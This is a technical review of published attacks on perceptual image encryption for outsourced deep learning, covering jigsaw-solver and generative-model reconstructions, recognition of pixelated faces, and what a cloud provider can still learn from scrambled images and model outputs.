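Some schemes for transformers therefore also shuffle the pixels inside the blocks, which destroys the edges that a puzzle solver compares. Chuman and Kiya (2022), in *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption*, attacked such a scheme using only encrypted images. An ordinary solver reconstructed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.35. A solver that first dealt with the pixel shuffling reached 0.97, close to a perfect copy.

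The scheme fails because it shuffles the pixels in every 8 by 8 square in the same way. A 224 by 224 image contains 784 such squares, and each provides evidence about how the pixels were shuffled. One image is enough to work out the shuffle, so using a new key for each image would not remove the weakness.

JPEG compression was the remaining possible protection, since it alters the pixel values along the edges. Chuman, Ono and Kiya (2023) tested this in *Security Evaluation of Compressible and Learnable Image Encryption against Jigsaw Puzzle Solver*, using a scheme designed to work with both JPEG and vision transformers. They encrypted 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from STL-10, a set of photographs 96 pixels wide, each under ten keys. The attacker again had only the encrypted images. With full colour resolution (4:4:4), the solver restored images even at JPEG quality 70.

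The attack did less well with reduced colour resolution (4:2:0), though in some images the solver still correctly joined 40 per cent of the blocks into one group. This scheme scrambles 8-by-8-pixel blocks, which are too small for 4:2:0, so JPEG blends colours from unrelated parts of the image. The blending hinders the attacker, but the classifier and the key holder receive the blended colours too.

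### Tanaka's scheme and pixel-wise encryption

Tanaka's scheme and pixel-wise encryption leave every block in place, so an attacker does not have to put the blocks back in order. The secret is how the schemes change the values inside each block or pixel.

In 2019, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues attacked their own pixel-wise encryption by training a small network on STL-10 photographs and their encrypted versions. When all images shared one key, the network recovered recognisable pictures, with an SSIM of 0.17. When each image had its own key, the network recovered nothing and the SSIM was 0.04. The researchers concluded that per-image keys made the method robust against ciphertext-only attacks.

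Chang and Case overturned this conclusion within a year. The network had failed because it relied on a fixed pattern across images, which per-image keys remove. Their attack instead used the similarity of neighbouring pixels within a single image. Pixel-wise encryption leaves each pixel in place with at most 48 possible original values, and in a photograph the right one is usually close to the values of its neighbours. From the encrypted image alone, they recovered enough of the outlines to make objects recognisable, though the colours were often wrong. They showed this on example pictures without giving scores, and noted that the simpler of their two methods would turn a drawing in pure black and white into a blank image.

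When all images shared one key and the attacker could have chosen images encrypted, recovery was complete. For pixel-wise encryption, one chosen image of the right size was enough to decrypt every other image under that key. For Tanaka's scheme, Chang and Case needed at most 16 images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they calculated that fewer would be enough. They recovered the original photograph in full colour. If a clinic used either scheme with a common key, the provider could decrypt the whole archive after getting a single well-chosen test image through the clinic's encryption software.

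They had no attack on Tanaka's scheme from encrypted images alone, not even a partial one. Later that year, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya came close to supplying one. They compared five methods on STL-10, three with a key and two that disguise images with a trained network. The table gives the average SSIM of the reconstructions, with the attacker's knowledge increasing from left to right:

| Method | Encrypted image only | Encrypted images and unrelated plain ones | Matched pairs |
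|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise, common key | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Pixel-wise, per-image keys | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Tanaka's scheme | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Disguising network, trained with a classifier | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Disguising network, also usable for training | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The first column uses Chang and Case's simpler method. Per-image keys made no difference to this attack, as expected, because it works on one image at a time.

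The most worrying score for a client is 0.72, which the attacker reached by training a network on 2,500 photographs encrypted under the target key and 2,500 different, unencrypted ones. A provider that receives 100 scans a day from a clinic would have 2,500 encrypted images after 25 days, and could get the unencrypted ones from public collections of chest X-rays. Matched pairs raised the score to 0.91, but the attacker could see what was in the pictures without them.

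Sirichotedumrong and Kiya judged both disguising networks robust enough overall, but for the second, this depends on no outsider obtaining the network. They argue that attackers cannot make matched pairs of original and disguised images because the network's weights are secret. However, a client needs those weights to disguise its own images. With matched pairs, the attack scored 0.74.

SSIM scores do not always match what a person sees. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya count the attack on pixel-wise encryption, which scored 0.17, as a success and the attack on the first disguising network, which scored 0.31, as a failure, because they also looked at the pictures. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, so a reconstruction with clear outlines but the wrong colours can score lower than a shapeless blur with the right brightness.

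Later schemes used per-image keys, block scrambling or both. Block scrambling stopped these particular attacks because none of them could handle displaced blocks.

### Faces from a generative model

An attacker can use a generative model, which produces new pictures after training on many examples, without putting displaced blocks back in place. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) used such models in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* to guess what kind of picture the blocks came from. Their attacker knows the encryption method and has the encrypted image and a large collection of similar unencrypted images, but doesn't have the key or the originals.

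The attacker can make training pairs by encrypting the collection under its own keys, because the result hardly depends on the key. MaungMaung and Kiya checked this with CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The lists for two encryptions of the same picture under different keys often had a similarity above 0.9. Using a different key for each image therefore gives no protection against this attack.

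Two kinds of model were trained on 28,000 celebrity portraits. One was based on StyleGAN, a generator specialised in faces, and the other on a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. For EtC images, the generated faces often shared the original's skin colour, apparent gender, beard or glasses.

For pixel-wise encryption, only the StyleGAN version gave convincing results. For Tanaka's scheme, the diffusion model reproduced some features correctly but added others that were not in the original. For Madono and colleagues' extension of that scheme, which scrambles both the blocks and their contents, the StyleGAN version produced only an average face. Tanaka's scheme did fairly well against the attack that worked best on block scrambling, although it had failed badly against the attacks of 2020.

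To measure how much the generated faces revealed, MaungMaung and Kiya ran a classifier on 19,962 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" or "bald". The classifier got 91.7 per cent of the labels right on the plain portraits, 80.5 per cent on the diffusion model's reconstructions and 76.6 per cent on the StyleGAN ones. They take this as evidence that the reconstructions reveal identifying information.

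The figures look much weaker when compared with simple guessing. Only about 2 per cent of CelebA's faces are bald and 7 per cent wear glasses, so always answering "not bald" and "no glasses" is nearly always right. Going by CelebA's published labels, choosing the more common value for each of the 40 attributes is right about 80 per cent of the time. The better reconstruction matches that score and the other falls below it. MaungMaung and Kiya do not give this comparison.

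The reconstructions may still reveal something. A model that draws glasses when it detects them will sometimes draw them on the wrong face, and these mistakes can cancel its successes in the average. Labels that split the faces almost evenly, such as gender or smiling, would be a better test than the overall average, because guessing gets them right only slightly more than half the time.

LPIPS, a learned score of how alike two images look, has a similar problem. MaungMaung and Kiya used it to compare reconstructions with originals, and their attack did better than the earlier ones on EtC images. But the earlier attacks produced no face, and any portrait probably looks more like another portrait than noise does. A fair comparison would include a random face from the same generator.

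Even a plausible reconstruction is not the original face, because the generator fills in details missing from the scrambled blocks with features it has learned from other people. Viewers cannot tell from the picture which parts are invented, so someone who treated it as a photograph could accuse the wrong person. MaungMaung and Kiya state that their attack cannot reproduce the original image and recovers only some of its style. They report no test of whether face-recognition software would match a reconstruction to the right person.

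On ImageNet photographs, the diffusion model recovered the general look but few details, especially in scenes with several objects. A similar model trained on chest X-rays would presumably generate a convincing chest, with or without a tumour, from any scrambled scan, so the picture would be poor evidence about the patient. The attack is better understood as guessing a few properties of the image than as decrypting it.

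### Who has tested the current schemes

The attacks of 2020 and 2023 are still the usual references. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broad survey, cites Sirichotedumrong and Kiya's study and MaungMaung and Kiya's as examples of recovering encrypted images by learning from data. Newer schemes mostly come with security tests by their own designers, and some, such as Sueyoshi and colleagues' scheme for object detection, come with no security tests.

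Four papers from 2025 and 2026 do report tests. Amin, Hasan and colleagues (*AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing*, 2025) scrambled medical images for a vision transformer. Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya (*CFE-PPAR*, 2026) scrambled video so that it survives compression and a transformer can still recognise what people are doing. Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues (*Bit-ViP*, 2026) hid the content of images under noise that even the owner cannot remove. Sun, Wu and Su (*Tilewise Domain-Separated Selective Encryption for Remote Sensing Imagery under Chosen-Plaintext Attacks*, 2026) encrypted only the sensitive parts of satellite images.

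| Scheme | Attacker in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | encrypted images only; two methods from 2020 | nothing recognisable in the examples |
| Lin and colleagues, same keys for all blocks | encrypted video only; puzzle solver | almost restored |
| Lin and colleagues, different keys for each block | encrypted video only; puzzle solver | nothing meaningful restored |
| Tanwar and colleagues | network trained to reverse the method | nothing recognisable in the examples |
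| Sun and colleagues, reused keystream | one chosen image | fully recovered |
| Sun and colleagues, different key for each tile | one chosen image | not recovered |

The medical scheme is the most relevant to clinics, but its security test is the least informative. Amin and colleagues cut each image into 64 patches, shuffled the patches and the pixels inside them, and inverted pixels. Their model labelled 94 per cent of encrypted brain scans correctly. They then tried the two attacks that Chang and Case had used against pixel-wise encryption. Both assume that every pixel is still in its place, so they were very unlikely to work here.

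Amin and colleagues report no test with a puzzle solver or a generative model. Sixty-four pieces is a small number for a puzzle solver, although an attacker would first have to deal with the shuffled pixels. Their other tests added noise and flipped bits in the training data, which measures how well the model copes with damaged images, not whether anyone can recover the originals.

Lin and colleagues chose a more suitable attack, an extended puzzle solver that does well on small blocks. Their scheme divides each video frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, divides each block into squares of 8 by 8, and scrambles both. The solver almost restored the video when all blocks in a frame used the same keys for their squares, but it recovered nothing meaningful when each block had its own keys. Chuman and Kiya had exploited the weakness of shared keys in 2022, and the designers use separate keys to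 counter it. The results are shown only as example frames, without scores.

Strong compression also defeated the solver for both versions. Lin and colleagues tested this with Motion-JPEG, which compresses each frame separately, at 0.4 bits per pixel. For the version with separate keys, this compression reduced action-recognition accuracy on a standard set of videos from 92.9 to 66.4 per cent. H.264, which also exploits similarities between frames, kept accuracy at 90.7 per cent for the same file size. Users would prefer H.264, but Lin and colleagues did not run the attack on H.264 video.

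They recommend new keys for every video to protect against attackers who have known or chosen videos. The developer would then have to adapt the model on the server to the new keys each time, which fits badly with the rest of the design. Their threat model also assumes that the attacker has only the encrypted video and the algorithm, but the untrusted server has the adapted model too. They did not try an attack with a generative model, although Kiya had worked on such an attack three years earlier.

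Tanwar and colleagues aim to prevent exact or nearly exact recovery, which they tested by training a network to reverse the method. They explicitly leave generative models for future work. They also show example images and report entropy, correlation and similar scores, but these scores are not evidence of security. With blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, their best model recognised 71.1 per cent of actions, compared with 79.1 per cent on plain images, but they say some edges stay visible. With blocks of 40 by 40, which hide much more, accuracy fell to 56.7 per cent.

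They also offer a proof of differential privacy. Under one setting, replacing one block changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65. But two different photographs of 200 by 200 pixels can differ in all 1,600 of the smallest blocks, and the factors for each block multiply, so the proof gives very little assurance that an attacker can't tell whole pictures apart.

### Selective encryption under chosen-plaintext tests

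Selective encryption leaves most of an image readable and encrypts only a sensitive region, such as a military site in a satellite picture. Sun and colleagues divide the picture into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and encrypt about 30 per cent of them with AES in counter mode. They assume that the attacker can choose images to be encrypted under the same long-term key, which is a stronger assumption than in most tests of perceptual encryption.

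As a check, they built a deliberately unsafe version in which all sensitive tiles of an image share one keystream. With a single chosen image, the attacker recovered the other tiles completely, with an SSIM of 1.000 on small grey versions. When each tile had its own key, the same attack gave an SSIM of 0.167. Both versions used AES, so the difference came entirely from reusing the keystream.

Sun and colleagues also trained two small models to predict a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale thumbnail from each encrypted tile. Using a separate key for each tile did not consistently lower the models' scores. The team does not claim that its method meets the indistinguishability standard and acknowledges that stronger models might recover more information.

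In these experiments, the simpler model reached an SSIM of 0.775 on a second collection of satellite images, with tiles encrypted using standard AES in counter mode. It almost certainly recovered nothing from the ciphertext. The tiles in that collection look much alike at such a small size, so a model can score well by producing a typical tile every time. A score of 0.775 can therefore mean that nothing leaked, while a score of 0.17 accompanied recognisable pictures in Sirichotedumrong and colleagues' 2019 test. SSIM alone cannot show whether a scheme is safe unless we also know what an attacker would score without using the encrypted image, and few published tests report that figure.

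## What the provider learns during outsourced inference

A provider may learn the diagnosis and which scans resemble each other even if it never reconstructs the clinic's scans. If the images are photographs, it may also learn who is in them. How much it learns depends on who holds the key and whether the provider can read the model's output.

### One scan, four arrangements

Suppose the clinic sends the same chest scan to the same classifier in four different ways.

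When AES encrypts the scan in transit, the clinic's computer and the provider's server agree on a new key for each connection. The server decrypts the scan and runs the model on it, so the provider learns every pixel and the result. An outsider who recorded the connection and obtained its key could read only that connection.

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted recommendations on sending personal data to countries outside the EU whose authorities have excessive powers to demand access. The Board knew of no technical safeguard that is effective when a cloud provider needs the data in readable form. Encryption in transit and in storage does not solve the problem if the provider has the keys. The recommendations do not discuss scrambled images.

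With perceptual encryption, the key is held by the clinic and by whoever adapted the model to it. The provider sees scrambled pixels, but the model's output is the same readable list of scores as for a plain scan, because the scrambling cancels out in the first layer. Chuman and colleagues write that their clothing classifier exposes "only visually protected data" to the cloud server. This is true of the photograph, but the server also determines what the person is wearing and sends the result back to the user.

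With homomorphic encryption, only the clinic can decrypt the scan and the answer. If the clinic's secret key leaks, everything it sent under that key becomes readable, but other clients are not affected.

With protected hardware, the clinic shares a connection key with the program inside the protected machine. The provider's staff see ciphertext going in and, if the program encrypts its answer, ciphertext coming out. A leaked connection key exposes one connection, but with a leaked attestation key the provider could pass off an ordinary server as a protected one and read every scan that clients send there.

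| Arrangement | Who can decrypt the image | What the provider sees of it | Can the provider read the answer? | What a leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES in transit | client and provider | all pixels | yes | one recorded connection |
| Perceptual encryption, common key | all clients and the model's developer | scrambled pixels | yes | all images of all clients |
| Perceptual encryption, per-image keys | client | scrambled pixels | yes | one image, if there is no shared key as well |
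| Homomorphic encryption | client | ciphertext | no | that client's images and answers |
| Protected hardware | client and the protected program | ciphertext | no, if the program encrypts it | one connection, or with an attestation key, all images sent to a fake server |

In all these arrangements, the provider knows who sent something, when, and roughly how much.

### How much an answer gives away

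A classifier's answer may be the most sensitive fact about the image. An employee of the provider who reads "tumour" next to a patient number learns the result without seeing the scan. Chuman and colleagues' classifier has only four possible answers, all harmless in themselves. But if the camera sends a picture only when somebody is in the room, the stream of answers also shows when people come and go.

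Other tasks reveal more to the provider. In Sueyoshi and colleagues' object-detection system, the cloud server returns a label and a position for each object. If a camera sends such images continuously, the provider can follow a person through a building without seeing the person's face.

Semantic segmentation reveals even more to the provider. For a street photograph of 768 by 768 pixels, the model of Hirose and colleagues produces 589,824 labels, one for each pixel. Colouring the pixels by label gives a picture of the street with the outlines of cars, buildings and pedestrians. About nine in ten labels were correct even on scrambled photographs. Scrambling may hide a face or a number plate, but the provider can still see the layout of the scene in the model's output.

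The model's developer could secretly rename the classes, as Syfer does with diagnoses. This is weak protection if the provider knows roughly how common each class is. For example, if one scan in twenty shows a tumour, the provider can easily guess that the rarer of two classes means "tumour". Renaming also doesn't hide the positions of objects or the outlines in a segmentation map.

### When many clients share a key

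A provider will usually want one model to serve many customers, but if the model's first layer matches a single key, every customer needs that key.

Suppose 50 clinics use the same classifier and one loses a laptop with the key on it. Whoever finds the laptop can unscramble any scan they obtain from any of the 50 clinics, including old scans the provider has kept. A new key protects only later scans. Each clinic therefore has to trust the other 49 as well as the developer. The provider is not supposed to have the key, but might get it by signing up as a customer under another name.

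Hirose and colleagues, who designed newer schemes, describe this risk. Their 2025 paper on classification treats the cloud provider as untrusted and the model's creator and other clients as "semi-trusted", meaning that they follow the agreed procedure but some clients may leak their keys or work with an attacker. In 2026, Hirose and colleagues wrote that a compromised common key affects every client and every image that depends on it.

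The disposable keys of Aso and colleagues were an early attempt to avoid this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 97.7 per cent on plain images, 88.1 per cent with a common key and 82.7 per cent with a different key for each image. The best version with restricted scrambling reached 91.4 per cent, but it only moved the blocks without changing their contents, so the encrypted image is a jigsaw puzzle of 196 pieces. One advantage over later arrangements is that the server sends the trained model back and each client runs it on its own computer, so the provider receives training images and their labels but no test images or predictions.

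The 2025 scheme does use outsourced inference, and all its clients still share the key for the order of the blocks. Hirose and colleagues tested what an attacker with this key could recover. They took 100 images from CIFAR-10 and 300 from Tiny ImageNet, put the blocks back in order but left the pixels shuffled, and ran a puzzle solver on them. The results looked much like the shuffled images, and the researchers concluded that the sensitive content stayed hidden.

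They also argue that known-plaintext and chosen-plaintext attacks do not apply, because such attacks are meant to estimate a key and every image has a different one. This is true of the pixel keys but not of the shared block order, which their 2026 scheme for street scenes does not use.

Lin and colleagues use new keys for each video, which limits a leak to one video. However, the model's developer needs every set of keys, so a break-in at the developer could expose all the videos. Lin and colleagues concede that an earlier perceptual method for video does not match the provable security of homomorphic encryption, though the perceptual method adds no delay and needs no change to the model's design.

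With homomorphic encryption, each clinic can generate its own secret key, and the provider can run the same model on ciphertexts from all of them without retraining or adapting it. Hirose and colleagues are therefore mistaken, in the case of inference, when they say that homomorphic encryption does not allow a free choice of keys and count this as an advantage over it. However, images under different keys normally cannot share a ciphertext, so the provider can process images together in a batch only if they come from one client.

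None of the schemes with per-image keys changes what the provider sees of the answer.

### Recognising a face without rebuilding it

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), two years before Tanaka proposed learnable encryption, that software can identify people in pictures that look unrecognisable. One of their examples is a newspaper photograph of a police raid on a drug gang, with the officers' faces pixelated, presumably to protect them from retaliation.

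They tested three ways of hiding a picture. Pixelation replaces every square of pixels with its average. Blurring, done with YouTube's automatic tool, smooths out detail. P3, designed for sharing photographs on social networks, encrypts only part of a JPEG file. It takes out the average of each 8 by 8 square and all the larger coefficients, encrypts them and stores them elsewhere. The small coefficients stay in a public image that a photo service can still process.

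McPherson and colleagues trained a network to name the person or object in hidden photographs without restoring the pictures. They trained it on labelled photographs that they had hidden with the method under attack, then tested it on other photographs. The attacker needs to know this method, but not the key that P3 uses for the encrypted part.

The experiments used the digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 400 portraits of 40 people (AT&T) and about 66,000 photographs of 530 celebrities (FaceScrub). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. P3's designers recommend a threshold between 10 and 20 for deciding which coefficients to encrypt, and a threshold of 1 hides the most.

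| Images | Guessing | Unhidden | Pixelated, 16 by 16 squares | P3, threshold 20 | P3, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.7 | 52.1 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 74.6 | 33.2 |
| AT&T | 2.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 83.8 |
| FaceScrub | 0.19 | 75.5 | 57.6 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On FaceScrub, the network picked the right celebrity out of 530 more than half the time, even though pixelation had reduced each face to 14 by 14 grey squares. Its accuracy on the unhidden photographs was only 75.5 per cent, so pixelation reduced correct identifications by about a quarter. On the AT&T faces that YouTube had blurred, the network was right 57.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers could not identify anyone by eye.

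The AT&T results need more caution because the test set has only two portraits per person. One photograph changes the score by 1.25 points, which explains how pixelated faces could score higher than plain ones.

In this attack, the network can only choose among people whose labelled photographs the attacker already has. A social network has such photographs of its users, but a company that receives images of strangers does not.

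McPherson and colleagues' pixelation result also applies to schemes that shuffle the values inside each block without moving the blocks, because these leave the same kind of mosaic, although the study did not test learnable encryption. Sueyoshi and colleagues' scheme for object detection and Hirose and colleagues' scheme for street scenes both work this way. The result would also apply to the 2025 classification scheme if the shared key leaked.

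Shuffling a portrait of 224 by 224 pixels within blocks of 16 by 16 therefore hides no more than pixelation did in the FaceScrub portraits. In a wider scene of the size that Sueyoshi and colleagues use, a face 100 pixels across covers about six blocks in each direction. The pixelated AT&T portraits had a similar number of blocks, but a face in a crowd is much harder to recognise than a portrait taken under controlled conditions. Neither Sueyoshi and colleagues nor Hirose and colleagues report testing whether a network can recognise people in their scrambled images.

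Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment at Meta in *Privacy Blur* (2025). They call the earlier datasets small and "somewhat toy". They used digits rather than faces because identifying people from obscured faces would have violated their privacy.

Their network correctly classified 83.5 per cent of handwritten digits reduced to 16 squares, almost exactly McPherson and colleagues' result at the same coarseness. On house numbers photographed from the street, it was right 55.1 per cent of the time with 16 squares and 23.8 per cent with four. About a fifth of the digits in that test set are ones, so the last result is only slightly better than always answering "1". Blurring hid the digits far less well, and the networks correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of blurred handwritten digits and 72 to 84 per cent of blurred house numbers.

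Their experiments also show that failing to restore an image is poor evidence that nobody can tell what is in it. A network trained on clear handwritten digits correctly identified 23.5 per cent of digits pixelated to 16 squares, and 23.4 per cent after a program tried to undo the pixelation. The network trained on pixelated digits identified 83.5 per cent of them.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a general result about reversible transformations. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of all photographs of person $k$, from different angles and in different light. The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ measures how far apart two such distributions are and is zero if they are identical. For any reversible transformation $M$,

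$$D_\alpha(M(P_k), M(P_l)) = D_\alpha(P_k, P_l).$$

The transformation never turns two different photographs into the same one, so two people are as distinguishable after it as before. Pixelation turns many different photographs into the same one, so it can reduce the divergence between the two people's photographs, and a black box over the face reduces it to zero.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the result to exact blurring, but it also applies to scrambling with one fixed key, which is reversible too. However, the result does not account for computing effort. AES with a fixed key and starting value is also reversible, yet an attacker without the key can do little more than notice repeated data. So the equation shows only that scrambling under a common key removes no information, not that a provider can use that information. In practice, networks that Ranke and colleagues trained on scrambled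 photographs, without any key, classified animals well above chance.

### Similarity under different keys

A provider could also compare scrambled images using a ready-made model such as CLIP, which represents each image as a list of numbers. For all the learnable encryption methods they studied, MaungMaung and Kiya report that two encryptions of the same picture often had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

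The finding explains why their attack with generated faces works without the client's key, but it does not show that a provider can recognise two encryptions of the same scan. For that, two encryptions of different scans would have to score clearly lower, and MaungMaung and Kiya give no such comparison. Scrambled images may all score highly with each other simply because they all look like coloured noise to CLIP. A small example shows how this can happen. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of

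$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 1}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98,$$

although the second numbers, which might be the only ones that depend on the picture, are opposites. The first number is the same for both and dominates the score.

MaungMaung and Kiya also found some similarity between encrypted images and their originals, which was higher for pixel-wise encryption and encryption-then-compression (EtC) images than for the other two methods. They describe this similarity as a score above zero, which is weak evidence because unrelated photographs usually score well above zero in CLIP too.

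Under a common key, a provider does not need CLIP to find similar scans, because many schemes preserve the distances between images.

### Which threats each arrangement covers

The mildest threat is a curious employee who opens files. AES in transit doesn't stop this, so the provider has to rely on access rules and logs. Perceptual encryption hides the pictures well if the blocks are small enough or shuffled, but it leaves the clinic's diagnoses readable. Homomorphic encryption hides both the pictures and the diagnoses, as does protected hardware if the program encrypts its answers.

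A data leak is more serious because the thief has time to work on the stolen data. If the provider stored the scans it decrypted, AES in transit no longer protects them. Scrambled scans are safer than plain ones, but the thief can keep them until a better attack appears, and if clients share a key, the thief needs only one of them to leak it. Homomorphic ciphertexts stay unreadable as long as the clinic's secret key does not leak with them. With protected hardware, the thief gets only what the program has written to disk, so the clinic needs to know that the program does not store scans unencrypted.

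A provider that deliberately trains models on the images it receives is the hardest to protect against. Perceptual encryption offers little protection, because its designers made the encrypted images suitable for training. The provider also already has labels, because its own model's readable outputs identify which scrambled scans show a tumour. If it learns another fact about a few hundred patients, such as their sex or whether they smoke, it can train a second model to predict that fact for the rest, as long as the scans contain information about it.

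Per-image keys do not prevent this, because the provider can train the second model on public images that it scrambles under random keys. For the 2025 scheme, the provider would also need the shared block order.

*Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, Suh and Devadas, 2024) works towards proven limits on such leaks for learnable encodings. It measures privacy against reconstruction and against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data is in a collection.

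Homomorphic encryption is the strongest of the four against a provider that trains on its clients' data, because the provider never has readable images or answers. Protected hardware also prevents this training if the program keeps no data and the provider cannot tamper with the hardware. A provider willing to train on patients' scans in secret might also tamper with its own servers, so the clinic has to judge how likely that is.
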